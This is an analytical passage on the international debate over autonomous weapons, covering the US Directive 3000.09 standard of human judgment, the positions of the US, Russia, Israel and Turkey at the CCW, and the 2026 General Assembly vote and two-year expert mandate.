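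### The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement is in the version of 25 January 2023, which is probably still in force, since Sari cites it in a 2026 working paper.

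The directive does not specify a number of seconds for human judgement or require a person to approve each strike. What counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon, place and mission. Judgement also differs from manual control. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding why, where and when to use a munition, even if software later picks the individual target.

The directive separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, the American delegation explained that the definitions focus on whether users can rely on a weapon to select and engage targets. A Switchblade that follows a vehicle its operator has marked would normally be semi-autonomous, while a munition that searches for and attacks any matching radar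 would be autonomous.

For a loitering munition that searches on its own, the directive would require several things:

- The developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- It must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator.
- Its operators need training and a control screen that they can readily understand.
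- Senior officials must generally review it before formal development and again before the army fields it.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not normally need the senior review, so a munition with recognition software and an approving operator could avoid it even if the operator has almost no time to check. The general standard would still apply. A reviewer could ask whether four seconds allows an "appropriate" level of judgement, but would find no answer in the directive.

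The requirement about time and area is more specific and useful. If a commander intends a munition to search two square kilometres for 15 minutes and it finds nothing in that time, it is not allowed to keep flying until its battery runs out. This requirement is close to the limits the expert group proposed in December. But the directive does not set a maximum, so the commander can choose six hours instead of 15 minutes.

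Its 2023 version also requires the use of AI in weapons to follow the Department of Defense's ethical principles, which call for AI to be reliable and traceable and for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. An American objection to those words in an international text would therefore not mean that the department rejects the ideas.

As a national policy, the directive can work faster than a treaty, and officials can apply it to a weapon before anyone fires it. But the government that wrote it can change it, grant waivers or interpret "appropriate" more loosely during a war, and other states have no right to enforce it.

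### Why states disagree about a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much to each government. Austria said in September that, without legal clarity, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. It also thought more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. Bangladesh argued that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security, and that delay would let new technology overtake the agreement states had reached. The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing IHL, including its proposals on human targets and military objects.

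By early September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were among the 128 full members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough.

The **United States** opposes a fixed requirement of "human control". Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that American representatives rejected the term in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that international humanitarian law does not require stricter wording, and that such wording could restrict legitimate military capabilities. In 2020, the American delegation also warned against speaking of machines as if they were moral agents, because this could suggest that the people who use them are less responsible.

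The American position has some merit, since a fixed rule that suits a search over a town may not suit a ship's defence against missiles. But "good faith" is a weak standard for preventing mistakes. The operator who took the farmer's shovel for a rifle may have acted in good faith. If "care" means doing what a reasonable person would do with another 20 minutes of flying time, the standard is stricter, and the United States is much closer to supporters of human control.

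**Russia** says that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that it sees no convincing reason for additional prohibitions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war causes. Russia accepts that human control is important for compliance but wants each state to decide what form it takes (United Nations transcript from the week after the adoption).

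No published test of a fielded munition yet supports Russia's expectation that autonomous weapons will cause less harm. Russian drone operators' attacks on civilians around Kherson also weaken the case for letting states decide entirely for themselves what form human control should take, although a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have stopped those attacks.

In the September debate, **Israel** focused on keeping the characterisation narrow. It argued that a human has already made the critical judgement when someone selects a specific target. That argument fits munitions such as the Harop, whose operator picks a target on live video, but it fits less well if the munition must find that target again an hour later without a link to its operator.

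**Turkey** joined the consensus with several reservations. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations. In its view, human judgement and control do not require constant direct control throughout a weapon's use, and a person may authorise a mission's parameters in advance. It also rejected using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

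Turkey is right that constant control is not always necessary, but its approach leaves open how old an authorisation can be before it no longer counts as control.

Turkey also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Companies want to protect these from competitors and enemies, but an outside inspector who cannot see the training data would find it hard to learn why a munition wrongly nominates members of one group as targets more often than another. A compromise might let inspectors run test images through the software and record the errors without copying the code. This would detect a difference in error rates, though it might not reveal the cause.

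Israel and Turkey have companies that make loitering munitions, and Russia and the United States produce and use them. This gives all four an interest in looser rules, but does not show that their legal arguments are wrong. Ukraine depends heavily on drones and is developing more autonomy to counter jamming, yet it supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

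### The General Assembly vote and the two-year mandate

In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. A News reported that the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Committee resolutions do not bind states, but no single government can block them, so they show how widespread support is.

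The 163 should not be compared directly with the 76 states that had backed negotiations in September, because many General Assembly members do not belong to the CCW. A government may also vote for a resolution in New York but hesitate when negotiators in Geneva discuss the wording of a binding protocol. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that more than 100 states favour a new treaty.

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Russia resisted stricter limits and drew out the talks, LB.ua reports, and the United States also opposed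 binding rules.

The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The group could recommend a binding protocol, but states have not promised to accept one. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons IHL allows states to prohibit and which they can regulate instead.

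The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both assessments are fair. The group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it now has to produce one. But Russia or the United States can still block a binding protocol in 2028, as either could in 2026.

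Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, where a majority could adopt it without the states that object. Governments did something similar with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia argues that discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia, the United States, Israel and Turkey could contain stronger limits on targets, area and time, but it would not bind several of the countries that make or use the most loitering munitions. A CCW protocol could bind all four, but they would probably accept it only if it left the form of human control largely to them.
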